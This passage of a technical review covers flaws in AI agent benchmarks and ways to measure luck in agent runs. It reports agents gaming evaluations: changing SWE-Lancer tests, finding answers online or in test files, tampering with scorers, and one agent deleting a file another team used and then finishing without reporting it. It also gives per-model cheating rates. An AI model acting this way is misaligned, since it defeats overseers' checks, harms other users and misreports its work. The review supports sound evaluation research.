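| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the best score on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it came last on all five games and lost 96% of its Asterix score, while DQN lost no more than 11% of its score on any game.

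Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions to hurt only programs that rely on determinism. DQN's results fit that aim, but Sarsa's fit it less well. Sarsa's Space Invaders score fell by 140 points, more than the standard deviation between its trials in either setting (86 and 31). Either Sarsa had been relying on determinism a little, or sticky actions made the game slightly harder for it.

Other researchers had tried milder changes, starting each game with a random number of idle steps or from a random point in a human's game. The game was still deterministic from there on, and algorithms like the Brute still did well. Replacing some of the agent's choices with random actions can penalize good players too. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, a player can stop moving just before the edge, and the last move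 is unlikely to repeat for long enough to carry the character over.

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as the standard for both training and testing. They planned to build sticky actions into a new version of ALE and published reference scores for 60 games.

### What a do-nothing agent passes

The empty agent, which does nothing, passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks but would pass only 6% of its retail tasks, because fewer of those involve an impossible request. Zhu and colleagues also describe a trivial agent that replies with the contents of the whole database. It passes another 2% of airline tasks, for a total of 40%, and another 3.6% of retail tasks, because the checker for these extra tasks only looks for a piece of database text somewhere in the reply.

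Where a task has only a few possible answers, a random agent is a better control than an idle one, because it will sometimes hit the right answer. (Random trades serve the same purpose in simulated markets.)

Zhu and colleagues built these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. Developers who follow it check that the correct final state is complicated enough that a trivial change won't produce it. Ideally, they also include an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. They look into odd results in trial runs as well. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

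The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table lists the errors the researchers measured, including those in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark they used as a case study.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Size of the error |
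|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Serve customers | An unchanged database passes impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | Agents can change the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers but not their layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Checks ignore irrelevant extra text and accept some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
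| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a web browser | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | Attack vulnerable websites | The checker looked for signs of one kind of attack, whether or not it worked | 32.5% too high |

These figures aren't all comparable. The 38% and 100% are scores an agent could get without any skill, and an honest agent might get little or none of its score that way. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that AI systems had already written, and the OSWorld figure is the error in one real agent's score.

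The table also shows why a benchmark can be flawed even if a null agent scores zero on it. A null agent can reveal only flaws that an agent can exploit without doing anything. An agent has to act to exploit SWE-Lancer's tests, and the faulty KernelBench programs were real attempts that more varied tests would have rejected.

Developers have repaired some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues fixed the CVE-Bench check and closed a shortcut in its test network. They had noticed the shortcut because agents passed one kind of attack in every trial run. Success rates fell by 10% after they closed it, and they put the total reduction in overestimation at 33 percentage points. OSWorld now has a repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified.

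### Reading a score of 45% when doing nothing earns 38%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and on 38 of them the correct result is to change nothing. The null agent passes only those 38. A new agent passes 45. The 7-point difference doesn't reliably measure how much better the new agent is than doing nothing, because at least three very different agents could score 45.

| Agent | Passes on the 38 no-change tasks | Passes on the other 62 | Total | Pass rate on the other 62 |
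|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 38 | 7 | 45 | 11% |
| Middling | 20 | 25 | 45 | 40% |
| Over-eager | 0 | 45 | 45 | 73% |

Let b be the number of tasks that the agent passes and the null agent fails, and c the number that the null agent passes and the agent fails. The difference between their scores is b − c, which is 7 − 0 for the timid agent, 25 − 18 for the middling one and 45 − 38 for the over-eager one. All three differences equal 7, so b and c can't be recovered from the difference alone.

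A significance test on the difference can mislead even more. If the 100 tasks are a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of b − c is roughly the square root of b + c, so the timid agent's lead is 7 ± 2.6 tasks and the over-eager agent's is 7 ± 9.1. The test would show that the timid agent is clearly better than a do-nothing agent but give no clear evidence that the over-eager agent is, even though the over-eager agent completed more than six times as many real transactions as the timid one.

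Rescaling the score doesn't help either. The usual formula divides the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, which here gives (45 − 38) / (100 − 38), or 11%. The formula assumes that someone without the skill behaves like the baseline. This works for multiple-choice tests if students guess whenever they don't know the answer. With four options, a score of 40% then means that a student knew 20% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. But an agent that misunderstands an airline customer may do something worse than nothing, such as changing a ticket against the rules.

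This seems to have happened to the GPT-4o agent on τ-bench. It scored 35%, so subtraction would give it a skill of minus 3 points. It must have failed some of the impossible tasks, because passing all of them would have given it a score of at least 38%.

Reporting the two groups separately is more informative. On the 62 tasks where the null agent fails, every pass requires the agent to act. The other 38 are worth keeping because a good customer-service agent has to refuse impossible requests, but a pass there should require evidence of a refusal, such as looking up the fare rules and telling the customer why the ticket can't be changed.

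### Failures that should have been passes

A null agent can reveal undeserved passes. To find undeserved failures, an evaluator can run a solution known to be correct or have someone read the failed runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks where agents operate websites or desktop programs. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

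Of the failures examined, 15.3% were wrong verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the failed runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. For example, one WebArena agent correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for, and the benchmark recorded a failure. In another 4.7% of the failed runs, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

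The kinds of error differed between benchmarks. On WebArena, the checker wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs. On AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web, the checker made no errors, but 5 of 23 tasks had broken, for reasons such as dead search engines. Dong and colleagues found no checker errors in 24 runs from WorkArena, where a program checks specific business records. With samples this small, the 95% interval for 5 out of 23 is about 10% to 42%.

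The 57 OSWorld runs came from the repaired edition, and 10 still had wrong verdicts. Some faults may come from the tools rather than the checker, since *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found tools that report success without making the requested change.

If 10.7% of an agent's failures are checker errors, an agent with a recorded score of 60% actually succeeded on about 64% of its tasks. This figure doesn't account for any false passes, which this audit couldn't detect because it sampled only failures.

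### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Sticky actions have a counterpart in coding benchmarks. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of software projects without changing how the programs behave. Some of their 14 kinds of rewriting are changes a programmer might make in ordinary work, such as swapping the branches of an if-statement and reversing its condition, or renaming a local variable to a synonym. Others are odder, such as splitting a piece of text into two joined parts or inserting code that never runs.

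For each altered copy of a project, a program picked three kinds of rewriting at random and applied them in randomly chosen files. These always included the files that the correct repair changes, so every copy differed in code relevant to the task. The program didn't change the test files, so the scoring rule stayed the same. To check that the rewriting was harmless, the researchers applied each kind at every possible place in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed.

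They then tested four models on two scaffolds, using 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the larger SWE-bench Pro. Each agent made 20 attempts at the original version of a task and one attempt at each of 20 altered copies.

Most of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark did slightly worse on the altered code. The largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points, and six of the drops were statistically significant. With 20 runs of each version and at most 28 tasks per combination, random variation between runs alone gives each comparison a standard error of up to 3 points, so the study could easily have missed real drops of 2 or 3 points. The drops were concentrated in a few tasks, and many others showed no effect.

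No model was the most robust everywhere. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold, mini-SWE agent, and the most affected with the other, OpenCode. An evaluator who tested it with only one scaffold could have reached the wrong conclusion about its robustness.

These drops are tiny compared with the Brute's, so most of the agents' passes don't seem to depend on the exact wording of the surrounding code. They could still depend on something the rewriting didn't change, such as the fault report, which could let an agent that had seen the repair during training recognise the task. Mahmud and colleagues also call their results a lower bound on the possible damage, because they chose the changes at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones.

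### Whether the altered task is harder

A lower score after an alteration doesn't prove that the agent had relied on a quirk, because the alteration may have made the task harder for everyone. Some of the changes in *A Jagged Frontier* probably had this effect. Two of the 14 kinds of rewriting plant decoys by copying a method name or a phrase from the fault report into code that never runs. An agent that searches for the name then finds an extra, useless result, which a human programmer would also have to read and rule out.

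On altered code, the average number of steps also rose by as much as 9.9% and the cost by as much as 22.9%, even in some combinations where the pass rate hardly changed. When a copy had too many decoys, agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original files, which undid the experiment. The researchers therefore limited the number of decoys.

An evaluator can estimate the added difficulty by testing an agent that can't be using the quirk in the same altered environment. On Asterix, DQN lost 11% of its score to sticky actions, while the Brute lost 96%. If the added difficulty affects both about equally, it explains only a small part of the Brute's loss. That assumption is shaky, since Sarsa lost 18%, but that is still far less than 96%. The coding study has no equivalent of DQN, because nobody knows which coding agents are free of the suspected habit, so a drop of 6.7 points could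 come entirely from added difficulty.

It also helps to confirm that the altered task is still possible. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security policies, replayed each task's official solution under the strictest policy before looking at any agent's results. When the solution no longer passed, the researchers tried to write a new one that obeyed the policy. Some tasks turn out to be impossible because the policy forbids an action they require, and failing such a task reveals nothing about the agent. A successful replay shows that the task can still be done, though it may take longer than before.

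The same study sorts failures by when the run ended. A run that used at least 95% of its time limit counts as a timeout, one that ended unusually early as an early stop, and the rest as wrong solutions. This sorting would be useful for altered environments in general, where extra wrong solutions are more worrying than extra timeouts. If most of the extra failures are timeouts, the alteration probably just added work, and a longer time limit should recover much of the lost score.

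Swapping the branches of an if-statement leaves the code about as easy to read as before, and nothing marks one version as the original. If an agent does better on the original than on copies changed only in this way, extra difficulty probably isn't the reason. Inserting dead code gives the agent more to read, so a lower score on those copies could reflect extra difficulty. Studies that use both changes would be easier to interpret if they reported the results for each separately.

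An evaluator may care about the lower score regardless of what caused it. Real projects contain dead code and misleading names, so a customer with a messy codebase would want to know how the agent handles them. But the evaluator needs to know the cause before claiming that the original score was undeserved.

### How often agents cheat

To find agents that exploit quirks, some researchers add a quirk instead of removing one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on people or language models to spot the cheating, but it can count only the planted shortcuts.

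Other measurements cover any cheating the agents come up with. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. In this report's terms, that is an unsound success, and the agent did not need a flaw in the test to achieve it.

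According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 still runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its exact rank among the better models therefore means little, though the gap between it and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. These rates describe Gray Swan's scenarios, so they don't show how much of a model's score on another benchmark came from cheating.

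Definitions of cheating and methods of detecting it vary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses a language model to read each run, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model misses some cases. NIST had people confirm every successful cheat that its transcript-reading tool found, and also warns that the tool may have missed others.

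*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether recorded passes can be trusted. One check determines whether each value in the answer appeared in the output of a command the agent ran, came from a file or the instructions, or was typed in by the agent itself. A correct value with no source is suspicious, but some tasks allow a direct answer, so a language model votes on the unclear cases. The other checks test whether the benchmark's grader gives the same verdict when run again, whether the agent's final report was true, and whether the result stays the same over five runs.

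Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did. These figures alone are weak evidence of cheating, because honest passes can fail the checks too. An agent that succeeds honestly but by chance fails the last check, and instability was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. A pass also fails if the grader can't run again offline. Still, all five agents that Sediqin and colleagues tested on Agents' Last Exam had some passes with no traceable work, and the rate of such passes differed between agents by a factor of ten.

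The largest measured effect on a benchmark score comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). The study had 22 models each attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding them lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. Models often cheated by finding the answer online or in the test's own files. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

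Kouremetis contrasts this with NIST's earlier finding of cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, another set of security tasks. The figures differ partly because NIST's is a share of all runs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs in the newer study, still about fifty times NIST's rate. The two reviews also covered different models and runs.

Removing the cheated passes may underestimate the score that the models would have earned honestly, because a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it. If the audit caught every cheat, 26.1% is a lower bound on the honest score. To measure that score, an evaluator has to block the shortcut and rerun the agents, as Zhu and colleagues did with CVE-Bench.

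## Restarting a run from the middle to see which steps mattered

Repeating a whole task shows how often an agent passes, but not which step decided the outcome of a particular run. To judge a single step, such as the 94th token in the two Paginator runs, an evaluator has to restart the agent from that step.

In counterfactual replay, the evaluator restores the state at a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. The control is a placebo continuation, a restart in which the evaluator changes nothing. It shows how often the agent would have succeeded without the change.

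### The procedure

1. Choose a step in a recorded run and restore everything as it was just before that step, including files, databases, running programs and the messages the agent had seen.
2. Carry out either the agent's original action (the placebo) or a replacement.
3. Let the same agent finish the run with the same settings and whatever remains of its step limit, then apply the usual end-state check.
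4. Repeat this several times from the same state with fresh random choices. The share of passes estimates the agent's chance of passing from there.
5. Compare the success rate after the replacement with the success rate after the original action.

An evaluator can also use only the original actions to trace how the chance of passing (V in the outcome identity) changed during a run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this chance for failed runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. They re-executed each run's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment. After every command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, and dropped the run at the first mismatch.

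They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50). Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 25 percentage points, they tested the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half that contained the change, until they had narrowed the change to a single step. Finally, they increased the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.

The same method works for a passing run, except that V ends at 1 instead of 0, so the evaluator looks for the largest rise instead of the largest drop. In both cases, V starts at the agent's success probability. If that is 10%, the rises in a passing run must exceed the falls by a total of 90 percentage points. This gain may be spread over many steps, in which case no single step accounts for the pass.

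### A worked example

Take the airline agent that overlooks the fare rules in nine runs out of ten. In the tenth run it opens them and goes on to pass. Suppose an evaluator restarts this passing run five times after each step and gets these results:

| Restart after | Passes out of 5 | Estimated chance of passing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the customer's request | 0 | 0% | 0–43% |
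| Looking up the booking | 1 | 20% | 4–62% |
| Opening the fare rules | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |
| Checking the ticket class | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Asking the customer to confirm | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |

The low figure in the first row suggests that the agent passed by chance. The largest rise, from 20% to 80%, comes when the agent opens the fare rules. Opening them was sensible, and the luck was that the agent did so, since it usually doesn't.

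Five continuations per step are too few to be sure of this, because the 95% margin of error on the 60-point rise is about 50 points either way. With 32 continuations on each side and the same success rates, the margin would be about 20 points.

Searching a whole run for the largest rise in the estimated chance of passing makes false findings more likely. Suppose an agent's true chance of passing stayed at 50% for 20 steps. With five continuations per step, the estimate would still rise by 60 percentage points or more from one step to the next 5.5% of the time, so the evaluator should expect about one such rise by luck alone. The evaluator should therefore retest the largest rise using only new continuations.

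*ForkGRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for language models, measured how reliably a few continuations show whether the chance of success has gone up or down. On school mathematics problems, estimates from two continuations agreed with estimates from 32 on the direction of the change 74% of the time. Agreement rose to 84% with four continuations, 92% with eight and 95% with sixteen. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability of small samples, because the samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations.

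If the environment is also random, the evaluator can separate the agent's luck from the environment's. In τ-bench, the evaluator can restart from just after the agent's message and again from just after the simulated customer's reply. Any rise in the success rate between those two points comes from the reply.

It may also matter whether the agent needed the information it found. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) replaces an observation with an outdated or blank one while leaving the environment unchanged. In the airline example, an evaluator could blank out the fare rules after the agent opened them. If the agent still passed four times in five, the content of the rules probably wasn't what helped.

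Like the outcome identity, restarts can't detect an unsound step that the checker ignores, such as a skipped confirmation.

### Reading the transcript instead

Having a language model read the run and point to the decisive step would take much less compute than restarting it. Shen and colleagues gave 47 failed runs to four language-model judges and asked each for the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of passing fell most. They then restarted the agent before and after 95 of the steps the judges had marked, at least 16 times on each side. At 64 of those steps, the estimated chance of passing didn't fall.

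Those restarts have a margin of error of up to 35 points, so they could have missed modest drops. The location of the largest drop is also uncertain, since only 13 of the 47 runs had 32 continuations on both sides of it. Even so, only four of the 95 marked steps had a drop of 20 points or more, and a judge that reliably found the decisive steps should have marked large drops much more often.

The two newest judges also marked a mistake in eight of ten passing runs. Those marks may be correct, because a passing run can contain mistakes, but they are poor evidence that the passes were lucky.

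### Scoring repairs against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses counterfactual replay to test how well language models diagnose failed runs. The runs come from OpsWorld, a simulation of an online shop's back office. Agents use 15 tools to look up records, issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock counts. In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds and avoid paying a different customer with the same name. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent.

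OpsWorld is deterministic, so the software can restore any state by repeating the recorded actions. It checks that every response matches the original byte for byte.

A diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own action. The score, called causal repair, is:

causal repair = (passes after the replacement ÷ 5) − (passes after the original action ÷ 5)

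The second term is the placebo. Canale and Soulis showed why it is needed by replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step. The agent then passed 27.7% of the time, although nobody had corrected anything. A useless diagnosis could have received that much credit without a placebo, but the random restarts scored −0.6 points once it was included.

The software also prevents the diagnosing model from passing the agent a plan by deleting free-text explanations from the replacement action and shortening other text. The model can therefore help only through what the action does.

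Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3, though it scored +47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment shows that a single well-chosen action can often rescue a failing run, but it doesn't show which model is best at choosing one.

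In one failed run, the placebos show how the chance of passing changed from one step to the next. The agent issued its last refund at step 42, sent an incomplete email at step 43 and finished at step 44. When it restarted with its original refund in place and wrote a new email, it passed three times out of five. When the incomplete email was also kept, it passed once. Nine models proposed a better email, after which the agent passed four or five times out of five. Another model changed the refund, which had been correct, from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, giving a causal repair of −60 points.

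Three passes against one is weak evidence that the email lowered the agent's chances, because with only five continuations at each point, the counts would often differ that much by chance. The stronger evidence is that replacing the email worked so consistently and that the checker had found nothing else wrong.

### Recorded successes that did not hold up

Before the main experiment, Canale and Soulis checked that each recorded result was stable. They restarted 78 failed runs and 65 successful ones five times each from the first irreversible action, such as a refund, leaving the agent's own action unchanged. They kept a failure if the agent passed at most one of the five restarts and a success if it passed at least four. This left 62 failures but only 41 successes.

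More than a third of the recorded successes therefore missed a bar of 80%. Some of them may still have been reliable, because five restarts measure the success rate poorly:

| True chance of passing after the restart | Chance of passing at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% |

An agent with a true rate of exactly 80% would miss the bar about a quarter of the time. If the true rate had been 80% for all 65 successes, about 17 would have missed the bar, with a standard deviation of 3.5. In fact 24 missed it, so some of them probably had a true rate below 80%. Some of the 41 that cleared the bar may also have had a low rate, since an agent with a true rate of 50% clears it about one time in five.

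The restarts also began partway through. By the first irreversible action, the agents had already done much of their reading, and a run that goes on to pass has often made some good choices. So the agents' chances of passing from the start of these tasks were probably lower, on average, than the restarts suggest.

Failures can be unlucky too. In a follow-up, Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, built on Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed about 92% of the tasks at the first attempt. They made 210 first attempts and repeated each failed task twice. They defined a systematic failure as failing at least two of the three attempts, and found three cases. When they restarted each of those three runs five times, the agent passed three times in one case and four times in each of the other two.

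Chance alone could have produced those three cases. If every task had a 92% chance of success, about 17 of 210 attempts would fail, and two or three of the failed tasks would fail again at least once in two more attempts.

### Crediting decisions in successful coding runs

Counterfactual replay can also help train agents. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so a useful search and a pointless one get the same credit if the run passes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, replace this shared credit at up to four steps per run. They choose steps where the model was uncertain about what to do, with a preference for edits and commands. At each one they restore the software project, make the agent take a different action and let it finish once. The credit for the original action is:

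credit = result of the recorded run − result of the alternative run

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

In one passing run, the agent had to fix a problem with numerical precision. At its third turn, it read the test file, which contained the tolerance it needed. In the alternative run, it read the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance and failed, so reading the test file received a credit of 1. In another passing run, the agent made a small correction to code that saves data. The alternative was a broad rewrite that broke a working function, so the small correction also received a credit of 1.

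Li and colleagues warn that a single pair of runs doesn't prove that a decision caused the result. The problem is worse when the recorded run passed, because the credit is then either 0 or 1, never negative, even for a bad decision. Suppose plan A succeeds 80% of the time and plan B 20%, and an agent chooses B and passes. The alternative run uses A and fails 20% of the time, so the bad choice gets an average credit of +0.2.

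Training can correct this because it includes the failed runs. Plan B fails in four runs out of five, with an average credit of −0.8 in those runs. Its average over all runs is −0.6, which is the true difference between the plans. The method is therefore sound over thousands of runs but misleading for a single passing run.

An evaluator can judge a single run without the bias by discarding its recorded result. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) return to the same state twice, once to run the original action and once to run an alternative, and compare the two new results. With plan B, this comparison averages −0.6 even if the recorded run passed. They choose the alternative without looking at the original action. If the choice depended on that action, the standard of comparison would shift with it, and training could reward a bad decision.

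Li and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model to compare their method with GRPO, a common training method that gives every step in a run the same credit. The table shows results after 24,000 ordinary training runs with each method.

| | GRPO | Counterfactual Rollout Replay |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Live | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| SWE-rebench | 27.9% | 32.6% |
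| Processor time (H100-hours) | 188 | 321 |

The new method used 71% more processor time because of the restarts. When GRPO trained for the same amount of time on the same machine, it reached only 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so the extra time doesn't explain the 5-point gain.

The passes also became somewhat more repeatable. In a separate test with eight attempts per task, the new method's model passed 41.2% of attempts and solved 23.9% of tasks every time, compared with 35.9% and 18.7% for GRPO. So 58% of the new model's passes came from tasks it solved every time, compared with 52% for GRPO.

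A smaller experiment tested whether the benefit came only from finding better runs. GRPO reached 33.3%, models trained on the alternative run whenever it beat the original reached 34.4%, and models that used the same kind of restarts to assign credit reached 36.2%. Comparing the runs therefore seems to provide useful information beyond finding better ones, though this result supports the credits only on average.

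### High agreement with almost no success

Researchers also use restarts to find the best way to rescue a failing run. They try several actions from the same state, then repeat the comparison to see whether the same action wins again. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, show that repeated comparisons can agree closely on the winner even when none of the actions rescues the run.

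In one experiment, researchers restored 12 failed states from Terminal-Bench tasks and had three models try three actions from each state: retrying, verifying the current result and handing over to a new agent. They ran each combination eight times, for a total of 864 runs. When they compared the actions using one run each and then repeated the comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna's results gave the same set of winners 85.4% of the time. In all of those cases, the three actions had tied because they all failed both times. Actions selected through these one-run comparisons succeeded in only 1.4% of new runs.

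More than half of the 864 runs failed because the model didn't follow the required format, so the 1.4% doesn't fairly measure how well these agents can recover. The result still shows that agreement is a poor measure, since failures of any kind can create ties.

The problem doesn't depend on every action failing. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time in one setting, and 20% and 10% in another. With one run of each action, the possible results are:

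| Result | 90% and 80% | 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first action passes | 18% | 18% |
| Only the second action passes | 8% | 8% |
| Both pass | 72% | 2% |
| Both fail | 2% | 72% |

The first action wins 18% of the time in both settings, the second wins 8%, and they tie 74%. Xu and colleagues prove that the pattern of wins and ties stays identical between the two settings however many runs the evaluator adds. An evaluator who records only wins and ties therefore can't tell a good pair of actions from a bad one, and also needs the average success rate, which is 85% in one setting and 15% in the other.

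Measures of difference, such as causal repair, also leave out the raw success rate. A gain of 50 points could mean that success rose from 0% to 50% or from 50% to 100%. Canale and Soulis report the raw rate as well, which was 55.8% for Grok 4.7's repairs. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on new runs and the share of comparisons in which everything failed. Evaluators can calculate both from data they already have.

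### When a restored state is not the same state

A restart is informative only if the restored state matches the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. It replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model's randomness couldn't affect the result.

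In one experiment, researchers saved 24 states, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. The restored data were identical to the saved data, but some runs still diverged. At a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did.

The snapshots had not saved the position in the random sequence. The environment draws a random number for each tool call, so partway through the original run it had already used some of the sequence set by the seed. The restored program had the right seed but started the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the original.

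Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed this fault, because all five copies of each state restarted from the same wrong position and so agreed perfectly. Checking the final score would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and so always got the same result. A language model might react to a failed call by changing its plan, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would change the outcome.

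How closely a restart must match depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

- **Exact replay** reproduces the same random events. An evaluator needs it to say what would have happened in one particular run if the agent had acted differently and the same tool calls had failed.
- **Replay that is equal in distribution** produces new random events with the same odds. This is enough to estimate a success probability, as in the airline example.

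Repeating the same random events would make an estimate of success probability less reliable. If all five continuations meet the same tool failures, they provide less information than five independent ones. But when comparing two actions, an evaluator can run them in pairs, using the same random events for both actions in a pair and new events for the next pair. Meng and colleagues do this to reduce noise.

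Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeatedly sent one such model the same text and seed, and none of the four comparable responses matched, though that is a small sample. On a system they controlled, all 34 responses matched. An evaluator who can't reproduce a model's output has to run many continuations and compare success rates.

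A placebo doesn't correct for a faulty restoration, because the placebo and the replacement both start from the restored state and an error in it affects both. The evaluator also needs to compare restored runs with ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues do this at the start of a task, where restored runs should pass as often as fresh attempts.

### Cost and missing runs

Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations to trace one run, or 15,576 for 47 runs. Canale and Soulis used 6,258 continuations, and their agents were small models. They estimate that leading models would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing per repair.

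The extra compute that restarts require can also cancel out their benefit in training. With total compute fixed, Li and colleagues' method beat GRPO by 2.8 points. When they doubled the compute required for restarts, the lead fell to 1.4 points, and when they quadrupled it, the lead disappeared. These figures come from a single training run for each setting, so the exact point at which the lead disappears is uncertain.

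Meng and colleagues save money by replaying only a random selection of steps. A predictor first estimates the credit for every step. If a step had a one-in-four chance of being selected and was, the method multiplies the predictor's error on it by four and adds the result to the estimate. For a predicted credit of 0.1 and a measured credit of 1, this gives 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7. If the step isn't selected, its credit stays at 0.1. The average is 0.25 × 3.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1, the measured value. This works well for training, where errors average out over many steps, but a credit of 3.7 is of little use for judging one decision.

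Some environments make continuations unnecessary. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studies agents that repair simulated computer networks. After every action, the software reconstructs the network and calculates exactly whether the action brought it closer to a repair. This takes little computation and has no sampling error, but it measures the state of the network rather than the agent's chance of completing the repair.

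Many other environments are hard to restore. Outside a simulation, an evaluator can't take back an email or return a live website to last week's state. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 coding runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate computers through the screen. The researchers restored earlier states by repeating the recorded actions, but differences in timing sometimes left the interface out of sync with those actions. They tried each restoration up to three times and excluded cases that still failed. Runs that researchers can't restore may depend more on chance than the ones they can, so the published results could understate the role of luck.

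Most of this research also starts from failures, because developers want to know what to fix. Shen and colleagues gave ten passing runs to their judges but didn't restart the agent from any of them. Canale and Soulis restarted successful runs but used only one point in each for calibration. Li and colleagues restarted passing runs at several steps, usually with one continuation per step. Applying Shen and colleagues' full procedure to passing runs would require only one technical change, to the curve-fitting, which assumes that the chance of passing never rises.

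## Comparing a successful run with other successful runs

Another option, which takes less compute than restarting the agent, is to compare the recorded steps of a passing run with those of other runs that passed the same task. This gives a process score, which is computed from a run's steps instead of its end state. A low score shows that the run was messy or unusual, but it is much less clear whether it shows that the run was lucky.

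In *AGENTLENS*, the main study of this kind, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a program of the same name to score coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. They call a passing run with a low score a Lucky Pass.

### How AgentLens scores a run

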